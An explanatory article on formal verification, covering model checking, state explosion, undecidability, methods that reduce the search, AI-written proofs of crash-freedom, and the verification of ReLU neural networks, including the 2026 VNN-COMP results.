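# State-space explosion and the limits of formally verifying AI systems

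## Model checking, exponential growth and undecidability

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system, such as a program, a circuit or a communication protocol, meets a stated requirement in every possible case. Testing covers only the cases that someone runs. This limitation matters most for concurrent programs, in which several processes run during the same period, because an error may appear only when their steps interleave in one rare order, and testers seldom control the order.

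Through the 1970s, verifying a program mostly meant constructing a proof by hand. Allen Emerson recalled in an interview with Communications of the ACM that this took about fifteen pages of proof for half a page of program. In the early 1980s, Emerson and Edmund Clarke, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, proposed model checking, in which an algorithm searches every state the system can reach to determine whether a requirement holds. If the requirement doesn't hold, a model checker can usually produce a counterexample, a run of the system that violates it. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis received the 2007 Turing Award for this work.

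Model checking has two limits. The number of states a system can be in grows exponentially with the number of its parts, a problem called state explosion. Also, no algorithm gives the right verdict for every program with unlimited memory. Both limits affect attempts to prove things about neural networks and AI agents, and are easiest to see in a program with a handful of processes.

### What a model checker decides

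Suppose several processes share a printer. At any moment, each process is idle, trying to get the printer, or in its critical section, the code that does the printing. Mutual exclusion is the rule that no two processes may be in their critical sections at the same time, because their pages would mix. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) uses a two-process version of this problem as its worked example.

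A state is a complete description of the system at one moment, with the value of every variable and the position of every process. With two processes and no other variables, a state is just a pair, such as (trying, idle). A transition system is a set of states with the steps that lead from one to another. Clarke and colleagues define it as a triple M = (S, R, P):

- S is a finite set of states.
- R is a set of pairs of states. The pair (s, t) belongs to R if the system can go from s to t in one step. Every state has at least one successor, so every run can go on for ever.
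- P attaches to each state the basic facts that are true in it, for instance "process 1 is critical".

In the printer example, one process moves at a time, and the model does not specify which one. Most states therefore have several successors, so many runs are possible from a single starting state.

A specification states exactly what the system must always or never do. Model checkers usually take it as a formula of temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In 1977, Amir Pnueli suggested using this logic to reason about programs. "Always p", written G p, is true of a run if p holds in every state from now on. "Eventually p", written F p, is true if p holds in at least one state, now or later. If C1 and C2 stand for "process 1 is critical" and "process 2 is critical", mutual exclusion is written G ¬(C1 ∧ C2), which means that the two processes are never critical at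 the same time.

That is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A system in which no process ever prints satisfies it, so a useful specification normally includes a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. For the printer it might be "always, if process 1 is trying, then eventually process 1 is critical". Clarke and Emerson's logic, CTL, adds a choice between "in all futures" (A) and "in some future" (E). This lets an engineer require that the system can always be restarted, meaning that from every state in every future, some future leads back to the start.

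The model-checking problem is to determine whether a transition system M satisfies a formula f when it starts from a state s. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) state it in much the same way in *Model Checking*, the lecture they published after the award. The result applies to the real system only if M represents that system faithfully. Sifakis warns in the lecture that nobody knew how to build faithful models of hardware and software together at the level of detail possible for either alone.

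### The search, step by step

A system might have two processes, each allowed to enter its critical section only when the other is not in its own. To check mutual exclusion, the algorithm collects every state the system can reach.

The search begins with (idle, idle). One step leads to (trying, idle) and (idle, trying). From those two states the system can reach three new ones: (critical, idle), (trying, trying) and (idle, critical). The next round adds (critical, trying) and (trying, critical). The round after that adds nothing, because in each of these two states the waiting process cannot enter and the printing process can only leave, which leads back to a state already on the list. The search stops with eight of the nine conceivable pairs, which proves that no run, however long, reaches the ninth, (critical, critical).

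Without the condition on entering, the search finds (critical, critical) after four steps, and the path to it is the counterexample: process 1 tries, process 1 enters, process 2 tries, process 2 enters. Clarke says in the lecture that some people use model checking solely for its counterexamples.

Checking that something "eventually" happens takes a little more than listing the reachable states. To find the states from which process 1 must eventually print, the algorithm first labels the states in which process 1 is printing. It then labels any state whose successors all carry the label, and repeats until nothing changes. In the two-process system with the entry condition restored, (trying, idle) never gets the label, because process 2 can try, enter and leave repeatedly while process 1 waits. This loop is a counterexample to the liveness property, so the system fails that property although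 it passes the safety property. The solution that Clarke and colleagues checked passes both. A program can do this by storing extra information, such as whose turn it is, but a single extra bit doubles the number of conceivable states, from nine to eighteen.

### Counting the states

If each process has three positions, n processes have up to 3^n states. An algorithm that examines a million states a second would take the following times to examine all 3^n.

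| Processes | States (3^n) | Time at a million states a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | under a thousandth of a second |
| 9 | 19,683 | 0.02 seconds |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion | 58 minutes |
| 30 | about 2.1 × 10^14 | 6.5 years |
| 40 | about 1.2 × 10^19 | 385,000 years |

Early model checkers could handle only the systems near the top of this table. Clarke told Communications of the ACM that he doubted the first algorithm, whose running time grew with the square of the number of states, could have handled a thousand states. The first implementation, called EMC, used a faster algorithm and verified designs with about 40,000 states, which is enough for nine processes but not ten. By 2009, Emerson estimated that plain enumeration could handle around a million states. That is 25 times as many as EMC handled, but enough for only three more processes.

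The number of reachable states has an upper bound of 3^n, which the system reaches only if the processes never constrain each other. The entry condition allows at most one process to be critical at a time, which reduces the number to (n + 2) × 2^(n−1). For forty processes, that is about 2.3 × 10^13 states, which would take 267 days to search instead of 385,000 years. The reduced count still grows exponentially, and at sixty processes it exceeds 3^40, the upper bound for forty.

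In general, n processes with m states each can have m^n states together. Data has the same effect. A counter of n bits has 2^n states, so one 64-bit counter has more states than the forty processes.

### Why the growth is unavoidable in the worst case

In their 1986 paper, Clarke and colleagues proved that their algorithm runs in time proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the size of the transition system, counting both states and transitions. Engineers, however, write a program or a circuit diagram, and a tool derives the states from it. Adding a fortieth process to the printer system adds perhaps one line to the description but triples the maximum number of states. An algorithm that is linear in the number of states is therefore exponential in the length of what the engineer wrote.

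Some algorithms avoid most of the states by working from the description. They do this very well on particular kinds of system, and by 2009 they had checked examples with more than 10^20 states. But Clarke claims in the lecture that the problem is unavoidable in the worst case, assuming that P is different from PSPACE. P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

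Checking a safety property from a description of the system is in PSPACE, because an algorithm can do it without storing all the visited states. One state of the forty-process system fits in 80 bits. To find out whether a bad state is reachable within 2^k steps, the algorithm tries every state as a possible halfway point. For each one, it checks whether the first half can be completed within 2^(k−1) steps, then reuses the same memory to check the second half. This is very slow, but the algorithm only has to store about one state per level of halving at a time.

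The problem is also at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Any program that decides a yes-or-no question with b bits of memory is already a transition system. Each state consists of the program's memory and its position in the code, and its instructions are the steps. The system may have 2^b states or more, but its description grows only in proportion to the length of the program and to b. Checking the specification "the program never outputs yes" answers the original question. A model checker that ran in polynomial time on every description would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time, and P would equal PSPACE.

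Most complexity theorists believe that P and PSPACE differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof that P ≠ NP would suffice, since NP, the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can verify in polynomial time, lies between P and PSPACE. That question was also open in December 2026. The theorist Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Anthropic had released an AI-written proof of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP the month before. Fortnow judged in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the same blog, that this proof provides no technique for separating P from NP.

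Even if P and PSPACE differ, it follows only that no polynomial-time algorithm handles every description, not that every algorithm must take fully exponential time. A result from October 2026 illustrates the distinction. OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic problem about whether a logical formula can be true, needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows slightly more slowly than n. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the algorithm gives nothing new for some other well-known NP problems, such as Traveling Salesman. It also does not speed up any real computation. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer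 could store a larger input.

### Programs with unlimited memory

Everything so far assumes a finite number of states. Mathematicians idealise programming languages by assuming that a program can always use more memory, so the number of states has no limit. Model checking is undecidable for these programs, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer on every input.

The root of this is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. The proof that no algorithm solves it goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. If an algorithm H did solve it, we could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. D would then loop for ever if H returned "stops", and stop if H returned "runs for ever". When D runs on its own text, either answer from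 H is wrong, so H cannot exist.

No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it guarantees mutual exclusion. Given any program P and input x, we can mechanically build a program Q with two processes. Q keeps both processes idle while it simulates P on x, and puts both into their critical sections if the simulation ends. Q therefore violates mutual exclusion exactly when P halts on x. An algorithm that decided mutual exclusion for every program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

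If Q breaks the rule, running it for long enough will show this. But no algorithm can confirm every program that keeps the rule without also passing some that break it. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every case given enough time. No verifier can be both for programs in general. Practical tools for verifying software usually give up completeness, so Sifakis lists "yes", "no" and "I don't know" as the possible outputs of a model-checking algorithm.

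Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. His theorem concerns partial computable functions, which are the functions that programs compute, including programs that produce no output on some inputs. If a set C contains some but not all of these functions, then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes belongs to C.

The proof reuses the construction above. Assume that the function with no output on any input lies outside C (if it lies inside, the same argument works for the functions outside C). Choose some program A whose function is in C. Given P and x, build a program that first runs P on x and then behaves like A. If P stops on x, the new program computes the same function as A, which is in C. If P never stops, the new program never outputs anything, so its function is not in C. Deciding membership in C would therefore again solve the halting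 problem.

Rice's theorem applies only to properties that separate some computable functions from others and depend only on which outputs go with which inputs. The theorem is often quoted without these conditions, as "every interesting property of programs is undecidable". But it is easy to decide whether a program has more than a hundred lines, or whether it stops within a thousand steps on a given input. Mutual exclusion concerns the states a program passes through, not its output, so Rice's theorem does not cover it directly and the separate argument with Q is needed.

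Both results show that no single algorithm is right about every program, and researchers have since used them to argue that there are limits on verifying AI in particular. But neither result makes any single program unverifiable. The eight-state search above settled mutual exclusion for one program, and people have proved properties of many programs whose memory has no bound. Majumdar notes that the general problem of software model checking can be undecidable while specific instances are not hard. Still, success isn't guaranteed for every program. Any fixed proof system that proves only truths, and whose proofs a computer can check, must fail to prove the safety of some program that keeps the rule. Otherwise one could decide the undecidable question by running a program while searching for a proof of its safety, because either the run would eventually break the rule or the search would eventually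 find a proof.

Real computers have finite memory, which makes these problems decidable. A program with b bits of memory and a fixed text has finitely many states, so a search of the reachable ones must end. The halting problem is also decidable, because a program with no outside input that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever. But the number of states can be very large, since one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible contents, about 10^2466. The construction of Q also still works when P may use only b bits. Checking whether Q ever breaks mutual exclusion is then the same kind of problem as in the PSPACE argument, and no algorithm solves it in polynomial time in the worst case unless the complexity classes P and PSPACE are equal.

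## Methods that reduce the search

Unless P equals PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can check every finite system, but the systems engineers build follow patterns. Circuits repeat the same block many times, processes often run the same code, and most steps of one process don't affect the others. Since the late 1980s, researchers have used these patterns to check systems with far more than the million or so states that plain enumeration can handle. Each method relies on a particular pattern and loses its advantage without it.

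### Storing sets of states as diagrams

The search in the printer example kept a list of states. Symbolic model checking replaces the list with a formula that is true of exactly the states the list would contain. In 1987 Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, realised that a model checker could store such formulas as binary decision diagrams, a data structure that Randal Bryant had developed.

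A binary decision diagram represents a set of states as a flowchart. Each node tests one bit of a state and has an arrow for 0 and an arrow for 1. Every path tests the bits in the same order and ends in a box marked "in the set" or "not in the set". To keep the diagram small, the program merges nodes that test the same bit and whose matching arrows lead to the same places, and it deletes any node whose two arrows lead to the same place.

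A binary decision diagram can represent all 2.3 × 10^13 reachable states of the forty-process printer system with only 121 nodes. Each state has 80 bits, two for each process. As we read through the processes in turn, we only need to track whether an earlier one is critical. This takes two nodes for the first process and three for each of the others, and the two end boxes bring the total to 121.

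The search then works on whole sets of states. The model checker starts with one diagram for the initial states and another for the possible steps, which covers the bits of a state and of its successor. In each round, it combines the diagram of the states found so far with the diagram of steps to get every state one step further on, and adds these to the set. For a fixed order of the bits, a set has only one possible diagram, so the model checker can detect that a round added no new states by comparing the set's diagrams before and after the round.

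The order of the bits can decide whether the method works at all. For example, a diagram that tests whether two n-bit numbers a and b are equal can alternate between them, reading the first bit of a, the first bit of b, the second bit of a and so on. It then compares each pair of bits before reading the next. Each pair needs one node for the bit of a and two for the bit of b, one for each value of a's bit, so the diagram has 3n + 2 nodes, including the two end boxes. If the diagram reads all of a first, it needs a separate branch for each of the 2^n values of a before it reaches b. This takes 2^n − 1 nodes for a, 2^(n+1) − 2 for b and the two end boxes, or 3 × 2^n − 1 in total. The two orders need 26 and 767 nodes for 8-bit numbers, and 98 and about 12.9 billion for 32-bit numbers.

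Finding a good variable order for a binary decision diagram is difficult, and some functions have none. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a circuit that multiplies two n-bit numbers, where the diagram for the middle output bit grows exponentially with n in every order.

Decision diagrams allowed model checkers to handle systems with more than 10^20 states, and later refinements raised this to more than 10^120. Those systems were manageable because their sets of states were regular enough to be represented by small diagrams. Regularity matters more than the number of states, and the same program can fail on a much smaller multiplier circuit. With b bits there are 2^(2^b) possible sets of states, and small diagrams can represent only a tiny fraction of them, so almost every set needs an exponentially large diagram.

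How an engineer describes the system also matters. Donaldson (2026), who worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years before turning to random testing, calls symbolic techniques brittle for this reason.

### Skipping equivalent orders and equivalent processes

In concurrent software, much of the state-space explosion comes from the many orders in which steps can occur. Suppose ten processes each have one step left, and none of these steps affects another. The processes can take these steps in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Together, these orders pass through 2^10 = 1,024 states, one for each possible set of finished processes, and they all end in the same state. If the specification does not depend on the states in between, checking one order is enough, and that order passes through 11 states.

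Partial-order reduction avoids exploring every order of independent steps. The tool first works out which steps are independent, meaning that they lead to the same state in either order and neither can prevent the other. At each state, it explores only some of the possible next steps and postpones others that are independent of them. It must never postpone a step forever, or it could miss an error. SPIN, a widely used model checker for concurrent software, uses this method.

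The saving shrinks when processes interact. If the ten steps form five pairs, and the two processes in each pair write different values to a variable that only they use, then the order within each pair affects the result. Five pairs have 2^5 = 32 possible final states, n pairs have 2^n, and the search has to reach all of them. Donaldson notes that the reduced state space usually still grows exponentially with the number of concurrent components.

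Symmetry reduction uses the fact that all the processes in the printer system run the same code. A state in which only process 3 is printing has the same possible futures as one in which only process 17 is printing, apart from the process names. The model checker can store one representative of each group of states that differ only in which process is doing what. In the printer system, a group depends only on how many processes are trying and whether one is printing. This gives 2n + 1 groups, so forty processes have 81 groups instead of 2.3 × 10^13 states. For some families of identical processes, checking one fixed number of processes shows whether a property holds for every number.

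Symmetry reduction can shrink the search by at most a factor equal to the number of ways to rename the processes without changing the system. Forty interchangeable processes have 40! such renamings, but forty processes that pass messages one way around a ring have only 40, the rotations. If such a ring had as many states as the printer system, the 267-day search would still take almost a week. If every process has a different priority, any renaming changes the system, so the method saves nothing.

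### Searching a fixed number of steps

Bounded model checking looks only for errors that occur within k steps. The tool makes k + 1 copies of the state's variables, one for each moment from 0 to k, and writes a formula that is true exactly when these copies form a run that goes wrong:

I(s₀) ∧ R(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ R(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ bad(sₖ))

I is true of the initial states, R is true of any two states that a step connects, and "bad" is true of the states that violate the specification. The tool passes the formula to a SAT solver, which looks for values of the variables that make the formula true. The solver tries values and derives their consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the combination of values responsible so that it can avoid trying that combination again.

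Any solution the solver finds is a counterexample. For the printer system without the entry condition, the formula has no solution for k = 3 but has one for k = 4, the four-step run in which both processes enter.

Clarke and colleagues describe a much larger case reported by Armin Biere. The circuit had 9,510 latches, each storing one bit, and so about 10^2863 conceivable states. The formula had 4 million variables and 12 million clauses. The solver took 69 seconds to find the shortest error, which was 37 steps long.

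If the solver finds nothing, there may still be an error at step k + 1 or later. A program that adds one to a 32-bit counter at every step and crashes when the counter overflows would pass every check until k exceeded four billion. The result is a proof only if k is large enough to cover every reachable state. In the forty-process printer system, 41 steps are enough, because all forty processes can try and one can then enter. An n-bit counter that starts at zero needs 2^n − 1 steps. Finding a large enough k from a system's description is hard in general, so engineers use bounded model checking mostly to find errors.

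A bounded search can still provide good evidence. Donaldson and his colleagues used one to examine the rules of two programming languages for graphics processors (GPUs). All the faults they found showed up in programs of modest size, and after correcting the rules, they found no more when they searched well beyond that size. Donaldson adds that this does not rule out larger problematic examples.

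### Merging states and splitting them again

An abstraction is a simpler model that merges states of the original. To build one, the verifier drops some details, for example by recording only whether a counter is zero. If the original can go from state s to state t, the abstraction must be able to go from the merged state containing s to the one containing t. Every run of the original therefore has a counterpart in the abstraction. If no run of the abstraction violates a specification, no run of the original does either.

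This argument works for specifications about all runs. It fails for "the system can always be restarted", which requires some run to exist, because the route back might exist only in the abstraction. An abstraction can also contain runs that go wrong although the original has no such run, which leads to false alarms. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement uses the false alarms to improve the abstraction:

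1. Build a coarse abstraction and check the specification on it. If it holds, stop, because it also holds for the original.
2. Otherwise, replay the counterexample on the original. If it works there too, stop and report an error.
3. If the replay fails, find the detail whose absence allowed the false alarm, add it to the abstraction and start again.

The following program handles requests and counts them. It must never acquire a lock it already holds or release one it does not hold. No other program changes its variables.

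```
repeat
    acquire the lock
    seen := count
    if a request is waiting then
        release the lock
        count := count + 1
until count = seen
release the lock
```

If the counter has no upper limit, the program has infinitely many states. The first abstraction records only the position in the program and whether the program holds the lock. The model checker finds a run in which the program acquires the lock, finds no request waiting and reaches the test in the "until" line. The abstraction omits the two numbers, so it allows the test to fail. The program then returns to the top of the loop and acquires a lock that it already holds.

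On the original program, the replay fails at the test. The program has just copied "count" into "seen" and has changed neither since, so the test succeeds and the loop ends. The verifier then adds the predicate "count = seen", a yes-or-no fact about the state. The copy makes it true and the increment makes it false, so only two combinations can reach the test. If the program holds the lock and the numbers are equal, it leaves the loop and releases the lock. If it does not hold the lock and the numbers differ, it goes back and acquires the lock. This removes the false alarm, and the proof covers every value of the counter.

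Microsoft used abstraction and refinement in SLAM, a project for checking software. Verifiers for neural networks also use this method, but they merge ranges of numbers rather than positions in a program.

The refinement loop may never end. For example, a program might start with x = y = 0, add one to both any number of times, then subtract one from both until x is zero. The verifier must prove that y is then zero. A false alarm with one round of additions may lead it to add the predicates "x = 1" and "y = 1". The next false alarm, with two rounds, may lead to "x = 2" and "y = 2", and this can continue forever. The predicate "x = y" would prove the property for any number of additions, but a verifier that derives predicates from one run at a time may never find it. Better ways of choosing predicates help with some programs, but because the problem is undecidable, none can work for all of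 them. If the system has finitely many states, the loop must end because each refinement splits at least one merged state, but in the worst case it ends only when the abstraction is as large as the original system.

People can sometimes supply a good abstraction themselves. Donaldson helped build GPUVerify, which looks for data races in programs that run on thousands of GPU threads. A data race is a conflict between two threads over the same memory location, so the tool checks an arbitrary pair of threads and treats the effects of all the others on shared memory as unknown. This made the number of threads irrelevant, and the tool could handle most of the programs in real benchmark suites. It also raised false alarms for programs whose safety depends on values that the other threads have written. Donaldson attributes the tool's scalability to this abstraction, which is specific to GPU programs,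 rather than to a general advance in verification.

### Proof by invariant

An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it always holds. In the printer system, "at most one process is critical" is an invariant. It holds at the start because every process is idle. Every step preserves it because a process can enter its critical section only when no other process is in its own, and no other kind of step makes a process critical. This argument proves mutual exclusion for any number of processes without visiting the states one by one.

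Proofs are seldom this short, because a condition can be true throughout every run and still be too weak to prove by checking each step. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step. It is never 7, but the condition "the counter is not 7" is not enough for a proof, because it allows 5, and a step from 5 would lead to 7. The stronger condition "the counter is even" works. For the lock program, a suitable invariant at the "until" line is "the program holds the lock exactly when count = seen", which combines the two predicates that the refinement loop used.

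The hard part is then finding the right condition and proving that every step preserves it, rather than searching states. GPUVerify generated many candidate conditions from common programming patterns and repeatedly discarded those it could not prove, until it could prove all the remaining ones together. This often worked. When it failed, the user got a false alarm that looked just like a real error.

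People can also write the proofs by hand in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step, but this takes a lot of work. The operating-system kernel seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of proofs. Donaldson cites the seL4 team's report that verifying the kernel again after adding one feature took about a person-year.

### Proofs written by AI

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem published the results of having Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write such proofs for 123 existing open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests software by feeding it large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes.

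The researchers turned existing tests into specifications. A test runs part of a library on some inputs, whereas its specification requires the compiled program to exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. There are more than 10^150,000,000 such inputs, so no search could list them all. Claude wrote proofs that the programs meet these specifications, and the proof assistant Rocq checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test calls into a library, and that the work took a few weeks.

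*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length of the proofs in its title. A Russian news item from OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of errors that earlier testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

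The guarantees have limits:

- They apply to the chosen entry points and do not rule out other errors in the libraries.
- They assume a single thread, so they do not deal with the interleaving that causes much of the state explosion in concurrent programs.
- They assume a fixed amount of memory and depend on a model of Linux and of the RISC-V processor architecture. They do not cover dynamic linking, in which a program loads libraries as it runs, or faulty hardware.
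- Anthropic could not prove every specification it tried, and it has published only a selection of the proofs.

The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program running under Linux. The project that produced the proof combines frontier AI models with expert guidance.

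Donaldson argues that AI suits this kind of work because proofs and invariants are hard to find but easy for a machine to check. A wrong proof wastes time, but the checker rejects it, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. He doubts that AI will change automatic search as much, since a language model "cannot make the state space of a system smaller". It could still help by adjusting solver settings or repairing a check that stops working after a small change.

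One could object that AI has become good at finding proofs, even though proof search is also intractable in general. Donaldson answers that writing a proof is more like programming than like solving a hard search problem. This seems plausible for software that people designed, because programmers usually have some reason to think their code works, and a proof can build on that reason. If a program is safe for no simple reason, finding an invariant may be as hard as finding an answer by search.

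A proof checker also cannot detect a mistake in the specification. A library that always returned the wrong answer without crashing would satisfy the no-crash specification. For another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of Python's behaviour. To compare it with the standard interpreter, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET describes the rest as known edge cases.

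## Verifying neural networks

A neural network gives a verifier less structure to use than software written by people, because its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, that a training algorithm has adjusted. In other ways a network is simpler than a program. A network that takes inputs of a fixed size, such as images of one resolution, computes each answer in a single pass through a fixed series of layers, with no loop that might run forever and no processes whose steps could interleave. Verification is still difficult because the number of cases a proof may have to cover grows exponentially.

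### Activation patterns

Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a function to the total, z. Many networks use the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is on when z is positive, and outputs z. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0.

An activation pattern records which neurons are on and which are off for a given input. The pattern determines whether each neuron outputs its total input or zero, so within one pattern the network's output is a linear function of its input. One linear inequality per neuron defines the set of inputs that produce the pattern. Checking whether any of these inputs leads to a forbidden output is a linear programming problem, solvable in polynomial time. A verifier could therefore cover infinitely many inputs by solving one linear program per pattern, but n neurons allow up to 2^n patterns.

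The standard example is ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. It uses 45 small networks, each with five inputs that describe the flight situation and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers of 50. Each neuron is either active or inactive, which allows 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90, per network. Most of these can't occur, because the first layer divides the five-dimensional input space into at most 2,369,936 regions, and each later layer can divide each region into at most that many again. About 1.8 × 10^38 patterns are therefore enough to cover every input, which is still far too many to check one at a time.

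In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified properties of ReLU networks without trying every pattern of "on" and "off" neurons. Their solver lets a ReLU's input and output disagree temporarily and repairs the disagreements as it goes. It considers a neuron's "on" and "off" cases separately only if repairs are not enough, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that many problems can be solved without this splitting. The original runs still took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

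### Turning a logical formula into a network

The verification problem is to decide, for a given network, whether any input that satisfies some linear inequalities produces an output that satisfies some others. If the second set describes bad outputs, such an input is a counterexample. Katz and colleagues also argued that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

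The original argument that verifying ReLU networks is in NP was to guess a counterexample and run the network on it. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) pointed out that nothing in this argument limits how many digits the counterexample needs. Sälzer and Lange instead guess an activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU neuron, and then solve the linear program for that pattern. This also closes the gap in the original argument, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution has one whose number of digits is polynomial in the size of the program.

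To show that the problem is at least as hard as the rest of NP, one can translate the logical formulas of 3-SAT into networks:

1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
2. Each clause becomes a neuron. For "a or not b or c", the neuron computes ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c). This is 1 if a and c are false and b is true, the only assignment that breaks the clause, and 0 for the other seven assignments.
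3. The first output adds up the clause neurons, so for inputs of 0 and 1 it is 0 exactly when every clause is true.

However, the inputs can be fractions. If every variable is ½, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, every clause neuron outputs 0, and even a contradictory formula appears to have a solution. A second output prevents this by adding up ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x. Each of these terms is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so both outputs can be 0 only if the formula can be true. Katz and colleagues' original mapping from real numbers to truth values had flaws, which later proofs repaired.

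The network in this construction has only one hidden layer, so verifying shallow networks is not easy in general. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard even if the network also has a single output, or if its weights and constants take only three different values.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Proving that no counterexample exists is harder. If every true property had a short, easily checked proof, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt.

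### Bounding and splitting

Modern verifiers try to settle many activation patterns at once. As an example, take the two-neuron network

g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1,

and the claim that g(x) is never more than 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5, but the verifier doesn't know this.

The method that requires the least computation finds an interval for each neuron's output. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and the second's between 0 and 0.5. These intervals give an upper bound on g of 1 − 2 × 0 = 1, which is too high to prove the claim. The first neuron can't output 1 while the second outputs 0, since x = 1 turns on both neurons, but the intervals don't capture this dependence.

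The triangle relaxation keeps track of how each output depends on x. Between x = −1 and x = 1, the graph of ReLU(x) lies below the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. The second neuron's output is at least 0 and at least x − 0.5. Together these give

g(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2 max(0, x − 0.5),

whose highest value is 0.75, at x = 0.5. This is better, but still above 0.6.

The verifier then splits on the sign of x. If x ≤ 0, both neurons are off and g is 0. If x ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs exactly x, so g(x) ≤ x − 2 max(0, x − 0.5), which is at most 0.5. Both bounds are below 0.6, which proves the claim, and 0.5 is the true maximum of g. The second neuron can still be on or off when x ≥ 0, but the verifier didn't need to split on it.

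Bound propagation computes such limits layer by layer, and branch and bound splits the cases that the bounds leave unresolved. Like abstraction refinement, branch and bound adds detail only where a proof fails. For ReLU networks, the combination is complete in exact arithmetic because splitting every neuron leaves only linear programs, though in the worst case there are exponentially many.

In a deep network, the two lower edges of each triangle would multiply from layer to layer. The CROWN family of verifiers therefore replaces them with a single line, using the fact that ReLU(z) ≥ αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example, this gives

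g(x) ≤ 0.5 + α + (0.5 − 2α)x.

The bound is 1 when α = 0 and 3 when α = 1, but α = ¼ gives 0.75, which is as tight as the full triangle's bound. The verifier adjusts the slopes with gradient methods like those used to train networks. Every slope in the range gives a valid bound, so stopping early loses only precision.

Other verifiers use zonotopes, which describe each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds x − x between −2 and 2, whereas a zonotope gives exactly 0. As *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) explains, zonotopes handle the linear part of each layer exactly. They lose precision at ReLU neurons that might be on or off.

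### The 2026 competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on the same problems and hardware of equal cost. In 2026 eleven teams entered thirteen tools. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time scores nothing.

The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU. It had also won in 2025, when it gained a way to discard parts of a case that the bounds had already settled. Its developers said this could cut problem size and running time by more than half on some control problems (quoted in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

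In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also solved all 245 instances in the smaller extended track. One set of 1,080 instances on tiny text classifiers made up almost a third of the regular track, and it solved all of them. Without that set, its rate on the regular track was 90.9%.

| Networks (all regular track) | Parameters | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
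|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

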